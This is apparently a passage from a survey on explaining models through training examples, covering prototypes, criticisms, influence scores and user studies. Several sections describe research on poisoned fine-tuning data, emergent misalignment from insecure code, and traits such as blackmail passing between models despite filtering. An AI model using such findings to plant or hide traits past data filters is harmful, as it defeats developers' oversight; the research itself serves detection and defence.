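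Replacing examples can give a different result from deleting them, as the cat example shows. Deleting the two nearest cats leaves three others, so the answer is still "cat". Relabelling those two as dogs makes the vote two dogs to one cat, so the answer changes to "dog". Something similar may happen in Gemini, where the remaining responses may still carry the trait while the replacements teach the opposite. Engels and Nanda still don't know which examples are responsible. One of their hypotheses is subliminal learning. Another is that the filters miss very mild instances of the trait, which a careful enough reader could find.

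In November 2026, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda described the same difficulty for attribution in *GhostBusters*. They write that a simple method, such as asking a language model to judge each document, can work well when a behaviour is obvious from the training documents, but that attribution is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset. They cite experiments in which negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship passed from one model to another even after researchers had filtered out the documents that obviously displayed them. Effects that readers can't see may still be detectable. Using datasets with a known hidden trait, Rosser and colleagues report that their method, GradDiff, can identify the trait without labelled examples of it.

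An example's effect can also depend on what else is in the training set. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) used small models and datasets constructed for the study. Some harmful examples had little effect when a model was trained on them alone, but changed its behaviour when harmless examples were added. Inspecting either set separately would not have revealed the danger. A score for one example describes its effect only within the training set used to calculate that score.

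## Using examples to describe the whole model

Most of the methods described so far explain one output at a time. Someone deciding whether to use a model, or what to fix in it, needs to know how it behaves on many inputs, and collecting individual explanations is slow. The oldest shortcut is to pick a few training examples that represent the rest. Newer methods add up influence scores over whole categories of training data, or look for the data that produced a general trait, such as hostility.

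### Covering a dataset with prototypes

Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, treat the choice of prototypes as a covering problem. Each prototype covers the training examples that lie closer to it than a fixed radius. A good set of prototypes covers nearly every example with a prototype of its own class, covers few examples with a prototype of another class, and is small. These aims give a cost to minimise:

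cost = examples left uncovered + times a prototype covers an example of another class + λ × number of prototypes

Here λ is the penalty for each prototype. Bien and Tibshirani usually set it to one divided by the number of examples, which is small enough that it only breaks ties.

Suppose seven examples lie on a line, with class A at 0, 1, 2 and 8 and class B at 5, 6 and 7, and the radius is 1.5.

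| Prototypes | Uncovered | Wrongly covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 (for A) | 4 | 0 | 4 + λ |
| 1 (for A), 6 (for B) | 1 | 0 | 1 + 2λ |
| 1 and 8 (for A), 6 (for B) | 0 | 1 | 1 + 3λ |

A prototype at 8 would cover the outlying member of class A, but also the B at 7. It would remove one error, add another and add a penalty of λ, so the method leaves it out. Finding the set with the lowest total penalty exactly takes too long on large datasets. Bien and Tibshirani prefer a greedy search, which keeps adding whichever prototype lowers the total penalty most and stops when none does. On the line, it picks 1 and 6 and stops.

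They also tried the method on 7,291 images of handwritten digits. The set with the lowest test error included only 7 of the 1,005 ones but 493 of the 1,194 zeros, because people's handwritten zeros vary more than their ones. Readers can learn this useful fact about the data by counting the images of each digit in the set. But the set contained 3,372 images, more than anyone will study, and each image after the first 458 covered only itself.

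A reader can predict the class of a new input by finding the nearest prototype. On the digits, this rule misclassified 2.49% of the test images, compared with 3.09% when it used every training image. On the line, it classifies six of the seven examples correctly but labels the A at 8 as a B. These prototypes come from regions where one class dominates, so they are a better guide to ordinary cases than to difficult ones. Bien and Tibshirani contrast them with older methods that shrink a dataset to speed up classification, which tend to keep examples near the boundary between classes. Examples near the boundary would represent a class poorly, but they would help a reader see where the predicted class changes.

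### Summaries of the data and summaries of the model

These prototypes summarise the dataset, because they were chosen using its labels. To summarise a model with the same method, one could replace each label with the model's answer. Suppose a model misclassifies the unusual A example at 8 as B. For any λ below 1, the optimal set now has one prototype for A, at 1, and two for B, such as 6 and 8. The example at 8, which was too unusual to be a prototype for A, can now be one for B.

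For the wolf classifier described at the beginning, prototypes of the wolves in its training data would show only wolves. A reader could see the flaw at once if the prototypes were instead chosen from a larger set of photos to represent everything the model classifies as a wolf, because they would include huskies on snow.

Prototypes based only on distance in the model's representation reflect which inputs the model treats as alike, but not which answers it gives.

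### Showing what the prototypes miss

Someone who sees only the prototypes at 1 and 6 has no reason to suspect that class A has a member at 8. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that prototypes are rarely enough for this reason, and propose showing criticisms beside them. Their method, MMD-critic, is named after the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of points differ. It uses a similarity that is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 with distance. In words, the formula that *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) gives for it is:

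MMD² = average similarity among the prototypes − 2 × average similarity between prototypes and data + average similarity among the data

The first term raises the total when prototypes lie close to one another, the middle term lowers it when they lie close to many examples, and the last doesn't depend on which prototypes are chosen. MMD-critic adds prototypes one at a time, each time taking the example that lowers the total most.

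To find the criticisms, it computes a second quantity for every remaining example x:

f(x) = average similarity of x to all the data − average similarity of x to the prototypes

A large positive value of f(x) means the prototypes underrepresent the region around x, and a large negative value means they overrepresent it. MMD-critic picks criticisms for which f(x) is far from zero, with a bonus for criticisms that differ from each other.

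If the similarity between two examples is exp(−d²), where d is the distance between them, it is 0.37 at distance 1 and 0.02 at distance 2. The best single prototype for the four members of class A is again the example at 1. When the averages include each point's similarity to itself, f is about −0.02 for the examples at 0 and 2 and 0.25 for the one at 8, so the example at 8 becomes the criticism. But if we ask for two prototypes, the greedy search picks the example at 8 as the second, so whether an example counts as a prototype or a criticism depends partly on how many prototypes the user requests.

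MMD-critic chooses criticisms without using a model's answers, but they are easy to mistake for the model's errors. In the reviews that NIPS (2016) published alongside the paper, one reviewer summarised the method as a way to find examples on which a model performs badly.

People can make the same mistake when they interpret the results. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) applied MMD-critic to the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10. Many of the criticisms were planes on a white background or planes with an unusual shape, and the survey concludes that most planes in the dataset are passenger planes in the sky. The examples support that conclusion. A caption also calls the sky background "important for the plane". If that means important to a classifier, the method doesn't support it, because a classifier trained on these photos might use the background or ignore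 it.

### Two experiments with people

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo tested MMD-critic in a small pilot. Participants saw photos of six related groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and had to assign a new photo to one of them.

| Photos shown for each group | Accuracy | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random selection | 55% | 1.31 |
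| Large unselected set | 56% | 1.86 |

The pilot had four participants, all men, who each answered 18 questions after three practice questions. The standard deviations ranged from 20 to 41 percentage points, so the advantage of adding criticisms could easily be chance. Jitkrittum (2017), who presented the paper to a journal club, listed the number of participants among the open questions. A reviewer noted that people might have done equally well with randomly chosen criticisms, which the pilot didn't test. The task was to learn the difference between kinds of fox, so it tested whether participants understood the categories in the data and didn't test whether they understood a classifier's behaviour.

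An earlier trial came closer to testing whether examples can convey a model. In *The Bayesian Case Model*, Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015) built a model that sorts data into groups while also finding a prototype and a short list of important features to describe each group. Under the model, members of a group are likely to share the prototype's values on the important features and can take any value on the rest. Suppose the prototype is green and colour has three possible values. If colour is important to the group, the settings from the paper's toy example give green a weight of 51 and the other two colours 1 each, so the expected share of green members is about 96%. If colour isn't important, all three get equal weight. In a set of recipes, one group had a generic chilli recipe as its prototype, and its important features were beer, chilli powder and tomato.

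The 24 participants each saw the ingredients, but not the names, of 16 recipes and assigned every recipe to one of four to six groups. For half the recipes, each group was described by its prototype's ingredient list. For the other half, it was described by an equally long list of the top ingredients according to LDA, a standard method for finding topics in data. Participants were right 85.9% of the time with prototypes and 71.3% with LDA, a difference of about 28 answers out of 192. They took about as long with either and had no preference, which suggests they hadn't noticed how much better they did with prototypes.

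The correct answers in this trial matched the model's own groups, so participants were in effect predicting the model on recipes that the description didn't contain, which is a reasonable test of a global explanation. One whole recipe conveyed a group better than a list of typical ingredients. The trial didn't test whether the model's choice of recipe was better than a random member of the group. The result also may not carry over to post-hoc prototypes for an ordinary classifier, because in the Bayesian Case Model, as in the case-based models described earlier, the prototype helps to define the group.

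### Adding up influence over groups of documents

Influence scores can reveal general patterns in a large language model's training data, even though a handful of texts can't represent all of it. In 2024 Ruis and colleagues traced language models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematics problems back to their training documents. For factual questions, the influential documents differed from one question to the next and often contained the answer. For mathematics, the same documents tended to influence answers to many problems of one type, and they often demonstrated a procedure, for example in a formula or in code. A reader who knows this could guess what sort of text supports the model's answer to a new problem of the same type.

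Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, chose the groups in advance. They consider scores for single documents too noisy to interpret, so they averaged the scores within each group. They crossed 24 topics with 24 formats to get 576 groups, such as question-and-answer threads about social life. The model was OLMo3-7B, whose developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes its training data. Matlin and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 documents per group from about 1.26 billion, for a total of 5.7 million.

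They then used a gradient-based method to estimate each document's influence on four sets of test questions. SocialIQA tests reasoning about social situations, and ARC-Challenge tests reasoning about science. Two parts of a test called MMLU cover knowledge of the social sciences and of STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). For each test, a group's score is:

group score = (group's mean influence − average of all groups' means) ÷ standard deviation of the groups' means

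The two social tests depended on different kinds of text. Matlin and colleagues report that, across the 576 groups, the scores for social reasoning had a correlation of only 0.06 with those for social-science knowledge, 0.09 with STEM knowledge and 0.22 with science reasoning. The other three tests correlated with each other at 0.76 to 0.86. Technical documentation had a strong positive influence on those three, while literature, social life and customer support had a positive influence only on social reasoning.

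The most influential group for social reasoning was, unexpectedly, customer-support text about literature. It scored +16.0 for SocialIQA and had negative scores for the other three tests. These texts average 245 words and contain a lot of dialogue. Creative writing as a format had almost no influence either way, so this result doesn't show that the model learned about people from stories. The 20 highest-scoring groups were split evenly between conversational text and expository text, such as guides and manuals.

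The map also gives every group equal weight, although the largest group in the real training data is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest. Suppose one group has 1,000 documents with a mean influence of 2, and another has a million with a mean influence of 0.1. The first looks 20 times as important on the map, but the second has 50 times as much total influence. The map therefore shows which kinds of text are influential per document, but not which kinds contributed most to an ability overall.

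Averages of single scores also leave out joint effects, such as the combined effect of the five cats in the earlier example of a vote among photos. Checking a group's score requires removing the group from the data.

Matlin and colleagues did this by making the model unlearn the documents in each of the 24 topics that had the most influence on a test, and separately making it unlearn random documents from the same topic. Unlearning the influential documents lowered accuracy on SocialIQA by 1.6 percentage points more than unlearning the random ones. On the two MMLU tests, the extra loss was about 0.2 points, with confidence intervals that included zero. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning the influential documents lowered accuracy slightly less than unlearning random ones.

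So the scores clearly passed the check for one of the four tests. Since both sets of documents came from the same topic, the comparison also tests the ranking of documents within a topic more than the differences between topics, which the map displays. Showing that literature matters more to social reasoning than software does would require comparing the damage across topics.

A reader of the map could roughly predict what a model would lose if a developer removed a certain kind of text, at least for social reasoning, but not how the model would answer a new social question. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) warns against recipes such as adding more literature to improve social reasoning. One model's map also may not apply to another. Matlin and colleagues repeated the work with two models trained on other collections of text. The unlearning effect appeared again,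 but the maps differed.

### Tracing a trait instead of an answer

Influence scores for a hostile answer reflect everything in it, and the hostility may be only a small part. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that recommended violence to someone who wanted revenge. Its answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions picked out training data about legal terms, tax relief and food.

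Their alternative starts by describing the trait as a direction v in the model's representation, for instance one that separates malicious answers from ordinary ones. If a(x) is the model's representation of x, the strength of the trait is f(x) = v · a(x). The influence formula from earlier still works with f in place of the test loss:

effect on trait ≈ −(1/n) × ∇f(x, θ) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The minus sign gives a positive score to training examples that strengthen the trait. The calculation still needs a test input x, so the result is only as general as the inputs the researchers choose. However, Kowal and colleagues found little difference between using one input and using five.

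They also tested two shortcuts that need no gradients. Vector Filter scores a training text by v · a(z), the strength of the trait in the text. Projection Difference subtracts from this score the strength of the trait in the response the model would have written without training on the example. If the training response scores 3.0 and the model's own response scores 2.8, the difference is only 0.2, so the model has little left to learn from that example. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with Projection Difference and 57 with Vector Filter. Although Vector Filter was the fastest, it measures only how much a text resembles the trait, not how much training on the text affects the trait in the model.

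To test such methods, researchers need a trait with a known source in the data, such as emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model on insecure code (training it further on a smaller dataset of such code) can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Kowal and colleagues used four datasets that each mixed harmless examples with an equal number of bad ones, such as wrong medical advice or faulty mathematics. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had a language model rate how malicious its answers were. Concept Influence changed the trait more reliably than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Vector Filter did well when the bad examples resembled the trait, as wrong medical advice does, but sometimes failed completely on the faulty mathematics.

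Shortcuts can be enough when harmful text looks harmful. Fine-tuning a model on all of a collection of real conversations written by people raised its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave a score of 0.8, and the model followed instructions just as well.

A high score still doesn't show what the model learned from an example. Kowal and colleagues therefore grouped the training data with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's representation into many features, each ideally with a recognisable meaning. For the question about revenge, the most influential groups now concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Such labels are easier to understand than thousands of texts, and removing whole groups also weakened the trait. But the sparse autoencoder came from a different model, Google's Gemma, so the groups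 may not match the distinctions the fine-tuned model makes.

### How well trait scores predict retraining

Some harmful examples contribute more to a trait than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo3-7B on about 6,000 pieces of bad career advice. Afterward, about 45% of the model's answers to a broad set of questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the advice made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

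They computed influence on the trait from ten answers to each of 44 questions. They weighted each answer by how much better or worse it was than the average answer to the same question, so features common to all the answers, such as being in English, roughly cancelled out. Scores based on half the questions predicted the effect on the full set equally well, which is good evidence that the scores describe a general tendency rather than a few particular answers.

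Someone who read the influential advice still might not see why it was influential. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for properties such as wrongness, potential harm, subtlety and overconfidence. The influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the relationship was moderate, and choosing data by these ratings changed the trait less than choosing it by influence. The researchers say they have not found a convincing explanation for what makes an example influential.

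The important examples also varied between models. Two training runs of the same model ranked the examples similarly, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 on bad advice about cars, and some were negative on career and educational advice. Examples that explain one model's misalignment can therefore mislead someone trying to understand another's.

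Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, found a similar difference when they compared 6,000 examples of insecure code with 6,000 closely matched secure ones. They scored each example by how closely its gradient matched the gradients of a misaligned model's harmful answers. When one insecure and one secure example are picked at random, the insecure one has the higher score 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model (chance is 50%). For Qwen, the scores of insecure and secure code differ across thousands of examples, but an example's score is weak evidence of whether it is insecure.

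Reddy and colleagues also used these scores to remove the 20% of examples in a large fine-tuning dataset whose gradients best matched those of unsafe responses. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated attack that tries to make them comply with harmful requests. The removed examples included failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic word problems, which few readers would associate with safety.

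All these traits came from fine-tuning data that researchers had chosen or could identify as harmful. Ordinary traits have proved much harder to trace. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee briefly fine-tuned OLMo3-7B on 25,000 examples and studied seven traits of the resulting model, including its use of bold type, its liberal lean and its tendency to tell people their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples by several methods, among them EK-FAC and a language model that read every text, then removed the top 10% or 25% and trained again. For most traits, this worked no better than removing random examples. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents mentioned feelings or concerns together with the word "valid", yet removing 10% of the data didn't reduce how often the model told people their feelings were valid.

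The same methods did work on a planted trait. Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, and 18.7% of its answers were misaligned. Removing a random half of the data lowered this to 13.9%, removing the half that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered it to 12.2%, and removing the half that the language model picked out lowered it to zero. Having a language model read the examples was so effective because half of them were harmless. In the career advice experiment, all the examples were bad, so a reader had much less to distinguish.

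Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of the seven habits in earlier training, as parts of a general assistant character, and that almost any fine-tuning brings out that character. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also produced most of the habits. If they are right, no subset of the fine-tuning data explains these habits, however accurate the scores. The exception was refusing harmful requests. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone didn't make the model refuse more often, and removing the top-ranked examples made it refuse less.

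## Whether examples help people predict a model and catch its errors

Simulatability is a person's ability to predict a model's outputs. Few experiments test it on new inputs shown without an explanation. More often, people see an input with its explanation and then predict or judge the model's output for that input. They can do well because the explanation reveals the answer or because they know the subject, even if they have learned nothing about how the model behaves on other inputs.

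### Predicting new inputs and edited ones

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran two tests designed to avoid these problems. In the forward test, which measures general understanding of a model, people study examples of the model's behaviour and then predict its outputs for new inputs. In the counterfactual test, which measures understanding of the model's behaviour around a single case, people see one input with the model's output and an explanation, then predict the model's output for an edited version of that input.

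The models classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, participants studied 16 inputs with their true labels and the model's predictions. Then, without referring back to these, they predicted the model's output for up to 32 new inputs. Afterwards they studied the same 16 inputs with explanations added and predicted the same new inputs again. The counterfactual test also had one round without explanations and one with them. The researchers balanced the inputs so that the model was right on half of them, so participants couldn't succeed by always giving the true answer.

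One of the five explanation methods was a case-based model related to ProtoPNet. It assigns each input the class of the nearest prototype and shows that prototype with up to six features that contributed to the match. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and some took part twice.

Before seeing any explanations, participants were right 69.7% of the time in the forward test and 63.1% in the counterfactual test. With prototypes, accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points in the forward test (95% confidence interval from −12 to 7) and rose by 9.5 points in the counterfactual test (1 to 18). Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people see them next to the input.

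The gain is weak evidence because it was the only significant result among ten, from five methods and two tests. If none of the methods had any effect and the results were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 40%. The forward result is also too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

One of the reviews shows how a prototype can help. It said that a film "pretty much sucks" but has a funny moment or two, and the model classified it as positive. The nearest prototype was a review of another film that was not great but acceptable, and the method marked "but" and "funny" as the words that made the two reviews similar. The edited review kept both words, and the model's answer stayed the same. Three of six participants predicted this correctly before seeing an explanation, and five of six did with a prototype or a LIME explanation. For another review, the method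 marked no words, so participants had to guess why the prototype was similar.

In the forward test, some participants found it hard to remember what they had learned from the explanations. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) reduced this problem by giving people one test item after every two training items. Participants could also edit the inputs and see how the model's predictions changed. The models judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and the explanations highlighted words instead of showing examples.

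People still struggled to predict the outputs. For the simpler of two models, they were right 53.1% of the time without explanations and 54.5% with them, so memory can't be the only obstacle. A general description of the larger model did help. When people saw the words that mattered most to a simple model trained to imitate the larger one, they became better at editing reviews to lower the larger model's confidence. People may find it easier to use a general fact about a model than to infer one from single cases, which training examples also require them to do.

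*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) directly compared examples with rules. Healthy participants imagined that they had type 1 diabetes, and a system advised them on how much insulin to take. In the paper's illustration, it is 8 degrees outside and the system advises a lower dose than normal. The rule-based explanation is that the system advises a lower dose below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal one above 30. The example-based explanation consists of two past days, one at 7 degrees when a lower dose proved correct and one at 31 degrees when a normal dose did.

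From the two days alone, the temperature at which the advice changes could be anywhere between 7 and 31 degrees. Van der Waa and colleagues therefore expected rules to teach people more about the system. Rules did make people slightly better at identifying the factor that had decided the advice, but neither rules nor examples enabled them to predict the advice in new situations.

A second experiment measured how well people chose doses with the system's help. Neither kind of explanation led to better decisions than no explanation, and both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong. Van der Waa and colleagues say this may be because both kinds describe what mattered in a single decision but not the general reasoning behind the system's advice.

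### Choosing examples by what a learner would infer

Methods that rank examples by distance or influence take no account of what a reader will conclude from them. Bayesian teaching treats an explanation as a lesson and chooses the examples that are most likely to lead a learner to the intended conclusion. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, applied it to an image classifier. The intended conclusion was the classifier's own answer for a photo, whether or not that answer was right:

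probability of choosing a set of examples ∝ probability that a learner who has seen the set gives the classifier's answer

Suppose the classifier calls a photo "flagpole", and there are three possible sets of examples. A learner would answer "flagpole" with probability 0.9 after seeing the first set, 0.6 after the second and 0.3 after the third. Each set's chance of being chosen is its probability divided by the total of 1.8, which gives 50%, 33% and 17%. Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a real person, so Yang and colleagues used a second image classifier as the learner, whose last layer they could retrain on a few examples.

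The 631 participants saw a photo and two categories, and predicted which category the classifier had chosen. Those who received examples saw two photos from each category, either a set that the method rated as helpful or a random one. Some participants also saw heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that affect the classifier's choice. Each person judged about 150 photos without feedback, and the classifier was wrong on two thirds of them.

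Yang and colleagues asked whether people project their own beliefs onto the classifier. Someone who recognises every object and assumes that the classifier does too will predict all its correct answers and none of its errors. Participants who saw no explanations came fairly close to this pattern, and explanations moved people away from it.

| | Correct predictions when the classifier was right | Correct predictions when it was wrong |
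|---|---|---|
| Complete projection | 100% | 0% |
| No explanation | 85.3% | 32.5% |
| Helpful examples and heatmaps | 78.9% | 44.0% |

Overall, explanations raised people's accuracy from 49.8% to 55.0%. This gain depends on the unusually high share of errors, because explanations made people more willing to predict a mistake. If the rates in the table stayed the same but the classifier were wrong on only a quarter of the photos, explanations would lower overall accuracy from 72.1% to 70.2%. They would raise it only if the classifier were wrong more than about 36% of the time.

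The examples also don't seem to have caused the reduction in projection. When Yang and colleagues analysed the parts of the explanation separately, heatmaps made people better at predicting the classifier's errors and worse at predicting its correct answers. Showing examples had no significant effect on either. Compared with random examples, helpful ones roughly doubled the odds that people predicted the classifier correctly when it was right, but were not significantly better when it was wrong. The result is therefore evidence about heatmaps more than about training examples, although in the paper's theory heatmaps are also a form of Bayesian teaching, because they come from applying the same selection to pixels.

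All these predictions were about the explained photo, and the method used the classifier's answer to choose the helpful examples. A correct prediction may therefore show only that the examples pointed towards that answer. Even so, the examples helped little with photos that the classifier got wrong. After seeing the explanations, participants never had to predict the classifier's answers for new photos without them, so the study doesn't show whether they learned anything general about the classifier.

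### Judging whether an answer is right

People often have to decide whether to accept a model's answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested how well 320 lay users could do this. Users saw photos, each with an image classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some users also saw the three most similar training photos with that label, and others saw a heatmap. One type of heatmap marked the main object in the photo without using the classifier. A third of the photos had correct labels and a third had wrong ones. The rest also had wrong labels, because the researchers had altered these photos slightly to fool the classifier.

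| Shown besides the photo, label and confidence | Accuracy on varied objects | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Main object marked | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photos | 76.1% | 57.2% |

For varied objects, similar photos raised accuracy by 3.6 points, about half the standard deviation between users. They did significantly better than two of the heatmaps, but the paper reports no significant advantage over showing no explanation. For dog breeds, similar photos significantly lowered accuracy, by 4.5 points compared with no explanation.

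Before each question, all users, including those who got no explanation, saw a short definition and three random photos of the predicted class. The experiment therefore tested whether adding photos similar to the input helps users who have already seen random ones. The benefit of seeing any examples, compared with none, could be larger.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a bee-eater that the classifier had labelled a lorikeet. The similar photos showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird lacked, so the mistake was easy to see. But two breeds of dog can look so alike that photos of the wrong breed seem to confirm the label. Kim and colleagues found the same kind of problem with bird prototypes in HIVE, where people were convinced by many explanations for wrong predictions.

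The result for dogs also depends on how often the classifier is wrong. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered photos and weighted the rest by how common each type is in practice, users shown similar photos reached 82.9% on dogs, the best result of any method. An automatic rule that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 50% scored 81.1%. Most labels in this set were right, which favored users shown similar photos or classifier-based heatmaps because they tended to accept more labels. Yang and colleagues' explanations instead made people expect more mistakes. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether an explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones or just changed how willing they were to agree.

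Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision on the varied objects. The six who saw similar photos averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 68.0%. The groups are small, and the experts who saw similar photos scored about the same as the lay users who saw them, who averaged 76.1%.

### Examples that make mistakes look reasonable

A good explanation of a model's error can make the error seem more correct. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) tested this with handwritten digits, which nearly everyone can read. Participants saw digits with an image classifier's answers and rated each answer's correctness from 1 to 5. One group also saw the three nearest training images, found by a twin system, while the comparison group saw three unrelated digits with their labels.

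In the first experiment, with 165 people, the average rating for wrong answers was 1.82 when people saw the nearest images and 1.62 when they didn't. In the second, with 184 people, the ratings were 1.40 and 1.24. These differences are about 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations. Ratings of right answers hardly changed. An earlier experiment by Kenny, Quinn and Keane had found the same pattern. *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) later reported the whole series.

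The effect was small, and people still clearly disagreed with the wrong answers, rating them below 2. The nearest images can also make a mistake understandable, as with the zeros that resembled the misread 6, so a slightly milder judgement may be fair. But it is a problem for anyone who uses the examples to find errors. Participants only rated answers they had just seen explained, so the experiments don't show whether they could have predicted which other digits the classifier would misread.

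Ford and colleagues also varied the share of wrong answers. In the first experiment, people rated wrong answers 1.23 on average when 3% of the answers they saw were wrong, and 1.99 when 60% were. As mistakes became more common, people judged each one more leniently but trusted the system less.

People judging digits in an unfamiliar script have to rely more on the examples. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, asked 98 English speakers to judge a classifier's answers for digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India. Half of the 36 answers were wrong. One group saw the nearest training images from a twin system. The other saw training images that a new method selected because they closely match a typical image of the predicted digit in the regions that matter most for recognising it.

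The new method made people more critical of wrong answers, which they rated 2.49 on average, compared with 2.83 in the group that saw the nearest images. The difference was about 0.6 standard deviations. Both groups rated right answers almost identically. Overall, 70% of judgements made with the new method were right, compared with 65% in the other group, and people took about 13 seconds per digit instead of 16. They did not find the explanations more helpful or trust the system more.

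The method's formula compares each training image with the typical image of the predicted class and leaves out the digit being explained, so it doesn't really select neighbours, despite its name. As written, it would choose the same three images for every digit that the classifier reads as a 4, and these would be closer to prototypes than to similar examples. Typical images make it easy to see that a digit doesn't belong to the predicted class, but they don't show why the classifier put it there. The images nearest to the digit may explain the mistake better, but that may also make the mistake harder to notice.

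The experiment shows that typical examples work better than the nearest ones for catching these errors. But it had no group without explanations, so either kind could still be worse than showing no explanation.

### Showing where the model was wrong before

A display of similar examples can include both their true labels and the model's predictions for them. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this with 26 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning. Half of them judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Each person first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with a model's prediction, eight with feature scores and eight with the two nearest training examples. The model was right on 62.5%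 of the 16 cases.

| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Prediction and feature scores | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Prediction and two examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

People did better with examples than either they or the model had done alone. The gain over working alone was statistically significant for professions (p = 0.04) but not for income (p = 0.07). No group saw the model's prediction without an explanation, so some of the gain may come from seeing the prediction and from judging each case a second time. The comparison between examples and feature scores is fairer, because the researchers randomised which kind of explanation came first.

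Chen and colleagues also broke down their results by whether the model had been right about the two examples. The totals across both tasks show where people got the right answer even though the model was wrong.

| Model's predictions for the two examples | Times shown when the model was wrong | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 20 (87%) |
| One wrong | 22 | 5 (23%) |
| Both right | 33 | 9 (27%) |

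Whenever the model was wrong about both examples, it was also wrong about the case being judged. Two wrong predictions were therefore a reliable warning in this experiment, and people heeded it. Without that warning, they usually missed the model's errors. The numbers are small and the cases differ in other ways, but the participants' comments are consistent with this pattern, as most of them mentioned the model's mistakes on the examples as a reason to doubt its prediction.

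The examples helped but revealed little about how the model worked. Chen and colleagues chose them by distance between the inputs themselves, which ignores what the model learned. In effect, the display showed the model's record on similar cases. This record may help users catch errors more than examples that reflect the model more faithfully but are shown without it. Users can see from it where the model fails, but not why. Chen and colleagues also didn't ask participants to predict the model's answers for anyone else.

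Copying the label of the nearest example would have given only 63% accuracy for income and 60% for professions, so people must have used the examples in some other way as well. As they thought aloud, they often described checking whether an example was really similar. One participant noticed that a biography and both examples mentioned "sophisticated" art venues. Both examples described professors, so the participant correctly rejected the model's answer, "teacher".

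### When people can judge the resemblance

These comments suggest one reason why the results differ so much. An example can expose a mistake only if people can tell whether it resembles the input. Most people can do this with hours worked or the colour of a bird, but not with breeds of dog. But in Yang and colleagues' experiment, examples helped most with unfamiliar categories, provided the classifier was right.

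The choice of examples may explain this difference. Yang and colleagues showed photos from both possible categories, so people could learn to tell them apart. Nguyen and colleagues showed only the predicted breed, so people who don't know dogs had nothing to compare it with. Nobody has tested this explanation directly in these experiments, and showing both sides didn't improve people's insulin decisions. Showing both categories also requires a shortlist of plausible answers, which the experiment supplied.

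Knowing a subject helps people notice a model's wrong answer once they see it, but it can mislead them when they have to predict that answer. Without explanations, participants in Yang and colleagues' study were worst at predicting the classifier's errors on the categories they knew best, presumably because they couldn't imagine anyone misclassifying them.

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its effect. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions of the model's output. For film reviews, a rating one point higher on a seven-point scale went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points.

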